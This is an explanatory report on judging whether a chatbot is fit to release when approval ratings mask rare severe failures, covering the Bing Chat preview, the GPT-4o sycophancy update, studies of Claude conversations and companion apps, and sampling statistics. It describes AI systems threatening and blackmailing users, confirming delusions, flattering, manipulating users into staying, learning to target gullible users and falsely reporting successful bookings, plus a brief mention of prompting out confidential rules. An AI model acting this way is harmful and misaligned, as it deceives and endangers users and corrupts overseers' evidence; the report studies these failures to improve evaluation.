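# Deciding whether a chatbot is fit to release when most users are satisfied but a few sessions go badly wrong

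## Which releases showed that user approval can hide severe failures?

A company tests a new or updated chatbot before deciding whether to release it to the public. Companies usually run the model through prepared questions, have staff and outside experts talk with it, and let a small number of users try it. Much of the evidence concerns ordinary performance, such as how often the answers are right and how much people like them. A model can do well on both measures and still go badly wrong in a few sessions, where a session is one complete conversation with a user. A session is a severe failure if the model threatens or manipulates the user, or otherwise does serious harm. The company should settle this definition before testing starts.

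Manufacturers face a similar choice when they can inspect only part of a batch of goods. They use acceptance sampling, a branch of industrial statistics, to decide from a random sample whether to ship the batch and to calculate the risk of passing a bad one. Two well-documented chatbot releases, by Microsoft in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025, show what can happen when a company relies on user approval instead.

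### Bing Chat, February 2023

In early February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat window that ran on a language model from OpenAI. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post of 15 February, Microsoft reported on the first seven days of testing with selected users in more than 169 countries. The company wrote that feedback was mostly positive, "with 71% of you giving the AI-powered answers a 'thumbs up.'"

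That figure is an approval rate, the share of rated answers or sessions that users mark as good. Microsoft wrote of feedback on answers and then of "71% of you", so the 71% could be a share of ratings or of the people who gave them. The company did not publish the number of either, or say how many answers went unrated. It also gave no separate figure for chat. The same passage lists summarized answers and the chat experience as different features, so the 71% may have reflected long conversations only slightly, or not at all. In any case, it was not a rate per session, and a user who gave one answer a thumbs-up was not rating the rest of the conversation.

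Further down the post, Microsoft acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. The company added that this took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it". That was probably true, but the remaining users could still have had very bad sessions.

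Some of those users were already publishing their conversations. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* collected several. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal what appeared to be its confidential rules and its internal codename, Sydney. Five days later, he asked Bing for its opinion of him, and it called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording in which the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" before its messages vanished from the window.

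The best-known session was that of Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, whose account also ran in The Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). About an hour into a two-hour chat, Bing declared its love for Roose. It repeated this for much of the second hour, insisting that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, Bing gave sensible advice with links, then went back to declaring its love.

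Bing's answer about the rake deserved a good rating on its own, but it came late in a session so unsettling that Roose had trouble sleeping afterwards. A count of thumbs-up ratings could therefore have missed the failure. Roose had also been satisfied with Bing a week earlier, when he wrote that it had replaced Google as his favourite search engine.

The published sessions show that Bing could fail severely when a curious user pressed it, but they don't give a failure rate. Roose admitted to deliberately pushing the chatbot out of its comfort zone, von Hagen was testing its limits, and people rarely post screenshots of ordinary conversations. Nobody outside Microsoft could work out how often Bing failed this way during the preview.

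Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. On 17 February, in a second post under the main title *The new Bing & Edge*, it capped chat at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one user question plus one reply. Microsoft justified the cap with usage data showing that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of chat conversations had 50 or more messages. But 1% is a large share when judging the risk of severe failures. Microsoft had said the trouble began at 15 questions, a point that every 50-message conversation has passed, so at least 1% of chats, and probably more, were in the risky range.

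The next week, in a follow-up, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* team attributed the cap to "a handful of cases", reported that many users wanted longer chats back, and raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Microsoft then added a counter showing users how many turns they had left. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), the limits later rose to 15 and 150, and by 25 March to 20 and 200. Twenty turns is beyond the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. Microsoft was also changing the model's behaviour by then, so the higher limit did not necessarily bring the old failures back, but user demand had clearly worked against the one measure that had prevented long chats.

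Microsoft had tested Bing before the preview. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work, describes several rounds of red teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and a method for measuring harmful content at scale. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, a second program played the user, and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the resulting dialogues. Staff had refined the labelling guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with human ones. Yet Microsoft did not learn of what it called "conversational drift" in very long chats until the preview.

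Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but an earlier complaint gives some reason to doubt this. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), a Fortune article, describes a post that a user in India made on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch. The user had compared a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney to a robot and then threatened to report it, and quoted replies that called the user "alone and powerless". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of an earlier chat feature, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. If the complaint was genuine, the warning came from a trial with real users, and one report on a support forum was not enough to stop the launch.

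### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

Microsoft received its approval figures and saw severe failures during the same weeks of a public preview. OpenAI had its approval figures before release and based its decision to release partly on them.

The model was GPT-4o, then the default in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week after the launch, explains how the company trains such a model. OpenAI starts with a base model trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, reward signals score the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and the weight of each shapes the resulting model.

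For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also made changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. The model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

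OpenAI reviewed candidate models in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also spent time talking with it, which the company informally called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, with some tests of answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Models that might advance the frontier went through further checks for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. No test in the deployment process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*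 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

The last step was an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had produced many candidates and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, a measure the product team considered very important.

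So user approval was used twice, as a training target and as evidence in the release decision. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up by agreeing with people would probably do well in a trial that counted thumbs-up.

Some expert testers who had talked with the model told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warnings were. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a problem but had no measure of it.

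The company considered holding the update back on the testers' word alone. It launched because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easy to understand, since results were favourable on nearly every measure the company had, and it had not agreed how much weight to give the impression of a few testers.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. A full return to an earlier version began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each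 week.

The rollback replaced HH with GG, a March version with the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are not specific to the few days when HH was in use, and the conversations did not necessarily cause the crises. They are also only the cases that reporters managed to find, with no known denominator for calculating a rate. OpenAI could not have supplied one at the time because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

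When the company did look, after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't measure how well the model treated them, so it is not a failure rate, but it shows how many people a share well under 1% can contain.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was proxy measurements or qualitative signals, and even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish more about minor updates. For big launches, OpenAI already issued a system card, which reports a model's safety tests and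 their results. But it had expected the April update to be subtle, and its release notes included little about the changes.

In its promise, OpenAI specified which kinds of evidence may stop a release, but not how much evidence is enough. It named no rate of bad sessions above which it would hold a model back.

### The decision

A lab must decide whether to release a finished model based on a limited number of test sessions. It can use these sessions to compute an approval rate, which describes the average rated answer or session. It also needs the rate of severe failure, which is the share of all sessions, rated or not, that go badly wrong. Two models with the same approval rate can differ a hundredfold in their rate of severe failure. A change that raises approval can also make severe failures more common, because some users will like the behaviour that harms them.

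The decision is harder because a test sample can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails severely in one session in 100,000, and 500 million people each hold one session with it a week. About 5,000 sessions a week would fail severely, yet a test of 10,000 randomly chosen sessions would have about a 90% chance of containing none of these failures. A model that never fails would produce the same test result, and withholding it would deprive users of a better product without preventing any failures. Before testing, the lab therefore has to choose what rate of severe failure it can accept and how much risk it will take of releasing a model that exceeds that rate.

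## Why do approval ratings miss rare severe failures?

Rare failures barely change the average approval rating, even when they are severe. A session that goes badly wrong may also never get a low rating. Most users don't rate anything, and those who do often rate an answer before they know how it turned out. Some users like the behaviour that harms them.

### Dilution

Suppose users approve of 80% of a model's sessions. A new version is just as good, except that it fails severely in 1 session in 1,000, and users approve of none of those sessions. Overall approval is then 0.999 × 80% = 79.92%, a fall of 0.08 percentage points.

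To notice that fall, an A/B test needs many ratings in each of its two groups of users, or arms. If the true approval rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of rated sessions per arm is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 means that if the versions were equally popular, the test would wrongly show a difference, in either direction, 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of this size four times in five. The part in square brackets measures how much individual ratings vary. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.7992, the formula becomes 7.84 × 0.3205 ÷ 0.00000064, or about 3.9 million rated sessions in each arm.

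The lab could instead inspect 3,000 random sessions of the new version for severe failures. The chance that all 3,000 are free of them is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The same two calculations for other failure rates give:

| Sessions that fail severely | Fall in approval | Rated sessions needed per arm | Inspected sessions for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
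|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4 points | 1,700 | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 points | 40,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 points | 3.9 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.008 points | 390 million | 30,000 |

When failures become ten times rarer, the lab must inspect ten times as many sessions, but the A/B test needs a hundred times as many ratings, because the formula squares the difference in approval.

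The last two columns are not directly comparable. Finding one failure in 3,000 sessions proves that the model can fail, but it gives only a rough idea of how often. Inspecting a session also takes far more work than counting a rating, and it helps only if the grader recognises the failure. However, the calculation understates how many ratings the A/B test needs, because it assumes that nobody approves of a failed session. If approval in those sessions fell only to 40%, each arm would need nearly 16 million ratings.

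Even unlimited ratings might not help. If the new version's ordinary sessions were slightly better, with 80.1% approval instead of 80%, overall approval would rise to 80.02% despite failures in 1 session in 1,000. The lab would correctly conclude from the A/B test that users preferred the new version on average, but would learn nothing about the failures.

### Who rates, and when

The 3.9 million sessions must all be rated, but users leave most sessions unrated. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs buttons for each response, held about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks. They rated at least one response in about 120 of those conversations, or 2%. At that rate, each arm of the A/B test would need almost 200 million sessions to collect 3.9 million rated sessions.

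*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) similarly found that users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to fewer than 2% of the reports that a research tool wrote. The researchers considered these ratings too sparse, and the users who gave them too self-selected, so they measured success by clicks on links instead. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) found a much higher rate. Users rated at least one reply in 19% of about 227,000 conversations with BlenderBot, a research chatbot from Meta, in late 2022. People who try out a research chatbot may be unusually willing to give feedback. None of these products is a mass-market assistant like ChatGPT, where the share could be different.

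If raters were a random sample of users, a low share of rated sessions would only make the test slower. But users choose whether to rate, so the effect of severe failures on the approval rate depends on what people do after a bad session. Suppose users rate 2% of ordinary sessions. If everyone who suffered a severe failure gave a thumbs-down, the failures in the example above would pull approval down from 80% to about 76%, and a small A/B test would detect the drop. If most of those users were upset enough to close the window instead, and only 0.5% of the failed sessions were rated, approval would fall by just 0.02 points. The lab cannot tell from the ratings alone which of these is happening.

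A little evidence suggests that people don't see the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as the place for serious complaints. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, tested a feedback tool with 13 eBay buyers and sellers. Some skipped the thumbs when a problem seemed serious or harmful, though the sample is too small to estimate how common this is.

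Users usually rate an answer soon after reading it, but bad advice may do its damage weeks later. They may also not know what the model has done. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes a simulated chatbot whose booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to mark the chatbot down when it admitted the error, but rated it well when it falsely reported a successful booking, because they had not yet discovered that they had no ticket.

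### Users who approve of what harms them

Ratings can miss harmed users who are unhappy, but they mislead more seriously when the harmed user is pleased.

The best evidence from real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 and looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads users to believe false things about the world, adopt value judgments that are not their own, or act against their own values.

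To protect privacy, the researchers had models do the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding, and left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each of these for the three kinds of distortion on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. For distorted beliefs about reality, the levels were roughly as follows:

- **None:** the model gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings.
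- **Mild:** it flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass.
- **Moderate:** it validates a questionable belief or gives biased information.
- **Severe:** it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot, or supplies fabricated information.

For values and actions, "severe" meant that the user systematically handed over moral judgments, or handed over many decisions in several areas of life.

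Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe levels of the other two kinds were less common, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. In one group of severe cases, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to assure users that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In another, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

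The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and wellness, about 5% for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. Because software development made up about 40% of all use, an overall rate can look reassuring mainly because so many people use the product for coding.

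The researchers examined ratings in a separate set of 563,612 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, across all three kinds of distortion. The pattern held across subject areas, so it does not simply reflect users rating personal conversations more kindly than coding ones. Each failure in the dilution example lowered approval slightly, but if failures raise approval, a larger A/B test only makes the lab more confident in the wrong model.

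The researchers also looked in users' messages for signs that the harm had actually happened. When the messages indicated that users had adopted a false belief, the share of positive ratings was again above average. When they showed signs of distorted actions or value judgments, the share was well below average. Those signs often included regret, as when a user wished they hadn't sent a message that Claude wrote. So users do give a model poor ratings for harm that they recognise in time, but someone who has just come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to do so.

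Approval of Claude rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. New models, changes in who gives feedback, and changes in how freely people discuss their problems may each have contributed. A lab that compared only the two approval rates would have concluded that its models had improved.

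The study has several limits:

- It mainly measures the potential for harm. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations, and signs of actions that users regretted or took on false premises in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because users seldom come back to report what happened.
- The comparison of ratings combines moderate with severe cases, so it does not show how users rate the severe ones alone. It comes from people who chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.
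- The grading is approximate. Opus 4.5 gave the same severity as a human labeller in 74% of 350 checks, drawn from 50 conversations, and came within one level in 96%.

The 0.076% is therefore a rough figure, and some of those conversations would not count as severe failures if the definition required serious harm.

### Training on ratings

Training a model on user ratings may make this problem worse. Williams and colleagues studied what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with prior safety training, and used another copy of it to play most of the users. After each round of conversations, they selected those with especially good or bad ratings. They then used a training method called KTO to make replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. They repeated this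 until the ratings stopped improving.

In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. The researchers then divided the users into two groups. Users whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist still rewarded encouragement, while more independent users gave more sensible ratings.

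Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. This earned the highest ratings because each group got the replies it liked, so the harmful behaviour raised approval during training. If the model failed half of the vulnerable users, the overall failure rate would be only 1%, which is one argument for setting a separate failure limit for them.

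Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the change, as the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as it had before training. Adding safety data to the training mix did little to prevent the behaviour in the therapy setting, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the total. The added data did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking simulation the chatbot went from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them.

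This 2024 result comes from small models and simulated users, although the researchers also saw harmful behaviour emerge in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They chose the 2% figure themselves and did not estimate how many real users would reward harmful replies. They also made the vulnerable users fairly easy to spot, but the effect persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

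Later evidence supports part of the argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product, and the Claude ratings show that real users sometimes approve of replies that may harm them. Neither case shows that a model learned to single out vulnerable people.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Preference models predict which replies people will prefer, and labs use them to score replies during training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked without it. Labs that train on more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can therefore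 avoid actively rewarding this behaviour, but this preference model did not reduce it either.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A/B tests often measure usage as well as ratings. OpenAI's, for example, treated daily return visits as a good sign. But companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, show that manipulation can also increase usage.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent an ordinary goodbye and recorded the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, some implied that the chatbot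 would suffer, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

These are shares of goodbyes, and many sessions end without one. In separate data from three chatbots, users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations. If users of the five apps said goodbye as often, roughly 4% to 9% of sessions would contain a manipulative farewell. A random sample of a hundred sessions would almost certainly include one, so dilution is not the main problem here.

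De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on users by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those whose companion said it had one more thing to tell them before they left sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Four other manipulative replies also kept people longer than the polite one.

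In a second experiment, with 1,160 participants, the "one more thing" reply made people more curious but did not change how enjoyable they expected further conversation to be, so enjoyment was not why they stayed. The researchers then showed written exchanges to 1,137 people. Readers recognised this reply, which had kept people in the conversation longest, as more manipulative than a neutral one, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app or criticise it publicly. Harsher replies, such as one in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, made readers more inclined to do both.

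The experiments measured short-term behaviour and stated intentions among paid participants, not thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They do show that a company could see more messages and longer sessions, with no rise in complaints, because its chatbot had become more manipulative.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings remain useful for finding common faults. If 1 session in 20 goes wrong and users dislike it, about 1,700 rated sessions per arm are enough to detect the fall in approval. Ratings also cost little to collect and come from real conversations, including kinds the lab's testers never thought to try.

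A thumbs-down is a fairly reliable sign that something went wrong. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that paid workers who reviewed rated replies agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. When users gave a reason for a thumbs-down, they usually said the reply made no sense or was off topic. Only about 1 in 20 of the thumbs-downs was for an inappropriate reply, so a lab that wants to find severe failures must look at the conversations as well as the number of thumbs-downs.

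Searching the disliked sessions can be an efficient way to discover what kinds of failure exist. In the dilution example, suppose users rate every session. Of 1,000 sessions, about 200 ordinary ones get a thumbs-down, along with the 1 severe failure. Severe failures are then five times as common among disliked sessions as among all sessions, so the lab needs to read only about 600 disliked sessions, instead of 3,000 random ones, for a 95% chance of finding one. But this search misses the session where the user gave a thumbs-up after Claude confirmed a delusion. To find failures like that, the lab has to inspect sessions at random, whether or not anyone rated them.

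## What counts as a failed session, and how accurately can failures be counted?

Before a lab inspects random sessions, it has to define failure for its graders, the people or models that label each session as a failure or not. If staff settle the definition only after seeing the results, they can get a model approved by dismissing its three worst sessions as jokes. Fixing the definition in advance prevents this, but graders still make mistakes, and when failures are rare, the mistakes can outnumber the failures.

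### Classes of defect

Manufacturers sort defects by seriousness. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a standard for inspecting samples of goods, defines a defect as any departure from requirements. A critical defect is likely to make the product unsafe for people who use, maintain or depend on it, or to stop a major item such as a ship from doing its job. A major defect is less serious but is likely to make the product fail or become much less usable. A minor defect has little effect on use.

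Applied to chats, the classes might look like this:

| What the model does | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens to hurt or expose the user | Critical | The user may panic or give in |
| Manipulates the user over many turns | Critical | The user may act against their own interests |
| Confirms a delusion | Critical | The user may act on it or avoid treatment |
| Flatters the user | Minor, or major if the user needed honest criticism | The answer becomes less useful |
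| Adopts a rude tone | Minor | The answer usually still works |

A severe failure is a session with at least one critical defect. If the model also flatters the user, the session still counts once, under its worst defect. Sharma and colleagues' severity scale also ranks confirming a user's delusions as worse than flattery.

The classes describe how bad a session is, regardless of how common the fault is. Most of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was probably minor or major in any one session, but it was so widespread that OpenAI withdrew the update. A lab therefore needs a separate limit for each class, which the military standard allows. Sampling standards also treat critical defects more strictly than major or minor ones.

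How a lab defines a class of failure can affect the count more than the model's behaviour does. If a lab counted every manipulative farewell as critical, roughly 4% to 9% of sessions on the five companion apps would be severe failures, but the share would probably be much lower if the definition required sustained pressure.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a kidnapper in a thriller, and the kidnapper threatens the user's character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views. The kidnapper's threat is performative, so the session should not count as a failure unless the model keeps making threats after the user has asked it to stop, or brings in the user's real employer and address.

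Role-play can also turn into something the user believes. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people whose chat logs showed delusional thinking. One had repeatedly role-played sexually with a chatbot, then asked it for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. After the user pasted this text into several conversations, the chatbot claimed that the user had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". The earlier request for role-play did not excuse this claim, because by then the chatbot was describing the real world.

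Persuasion that the user asked for needs a different test. Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. A persuasive essay written on request does not do that, and neither does an accurate account of the risks of smoking for a user who wants help to quit. But if the model invents a diagnosis to frighten the smoker, the session should count as manipulation, because the user agreed to hear arguments but did not agree to be deceived.

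A lab must also decide whether a session counts as failed when the chatbot tries to manipulate the user but doesn't succeed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates process harm, which comes from undermining someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does. The EU's AI Act focuses on outcome harm and prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In nine experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

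A count of manipulative sessions therefore doesn't show how many users were harmed. But before release, a lab usually has only transcripts, which rarely show what users did afterwards, so it has to count attempts at manipulation, including clumsy ones that would fool nobody.

Manipulation is hardest to recognise when it develops slowly. Over twenty turns, a chatbot might agree that a user's friend seems distant, suggest that the friend is jealous, advise keeping a secret from the friend, and then say that nobody else understands the user. A grader judging each message separately could pass them all. Sharma and colleagues found that distortion of reality usually intensified as conversations went on, and that the persecution cases typically ran for 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Moore and colleagues' model grader was given each message with only the three before it. That was enough to label individual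 messages, but a grader looking for sustained manipulation must read the whole session.

The grader should also have to cite evidence for its judgment. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in mental health conversations with adolescents, the grader must cite the messages that made a rule apply and the replies it used for the score. A lab could likewise require graders to cite several messages that push the user in the same direction before labeling a session as sustained manipulation.

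### Messages, sessions and user-weeks

A lab can count failures per message, per session or per user-week (one user's activity over one week). The same behaviour gives a different failure rate for each unit.

Counting messages suits tests of single replies. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent models the same prompts many times and estimated the chance that any one reply would fail. Broadwater counted every reply that the grader did not label safe and coherent, so gibberish was a failure too. If each reply has a failure probability m and failures are independent, a session with k replies fails with probability:

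1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If 1 in 10,000 messages is bad and each session has 20 messages, about 1 in 500 sessions will contain a bad message, assuming failures are independent. But failures within a session are rarely independent. A chatbot that has threatened a user once may well do it again, so the same number of bad messages may occur in fewer sessions.

User-weeks can capture harm that builds up over several conversations. If 1 session in 10,000 fails and each user has ten sessions a week, up to about 1 user in 1,000 has a failed session each week, or fewer if some users have several. A lab cannot easily measure failures per user-week before release because it would have to follow users, or realistic simulations of them, for a week. Sessions are the best unit for the release decision because they are long enough to show most manipulation and a lab can sample them at random.

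How common distress appears to be depends heavily on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If both figures cover the same week and users send an average of M messages, then users with such signs send an average of 0.0001M ÷ 0.0007, or M ÷ 7, messages that show them. If M is 35, that is five messages. They could all be in one session or spread across five, so the two figures do not give a rate per session.

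Both figures measure signs of distress in users, not failures by the model. In a separate test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader found that 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 27% for the previous version. But OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so multiplying the 8% of replies that failed by the 0.01% of messages would not give the failure rate in ordinary use.

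OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.706 for the updated model on harassment and threats, meaning that the grader found disallowed content in about 29% of its replies. The prompts were deliberately hard, so this figure does not show how often ChatGPT produces such content in ordinary use. OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in real mental health conversations had fallen by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after the change.

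### How false alarms distort the count

Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is a severe failure. A model grader has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the failures, and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it passes 99.9% of the other sessions. On average, a million sessions would give:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other sessions | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
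| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags 0.109% of sessions, nearly 11 times the true failure rate. Only 90 of its 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are real failures. Good sessions outnumber bad ones by so much that even a tiny false-alarm rate produces most of the flags.

If the lab knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards. Let π be the true failure rate, p the share of sessions flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from failures that the grader catches and good sessions that it wrongly flags:

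p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

π = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ 0.899 is about 0.0001, the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

In practice the lab can only estimate the specificity, and a small error ruins the result. If the lab estimated 99.91% instead of 99.9%, the corrected failure rate would double to about 2 in 10,000. If it estimated 99.89%, the corrected rate would be negative.

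Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. The lab estimates the grader's error rates from a calibration set, which people have also labelled. If the grader labels n test sessions, and the calibration set contains m₀ good sessions and m₁ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

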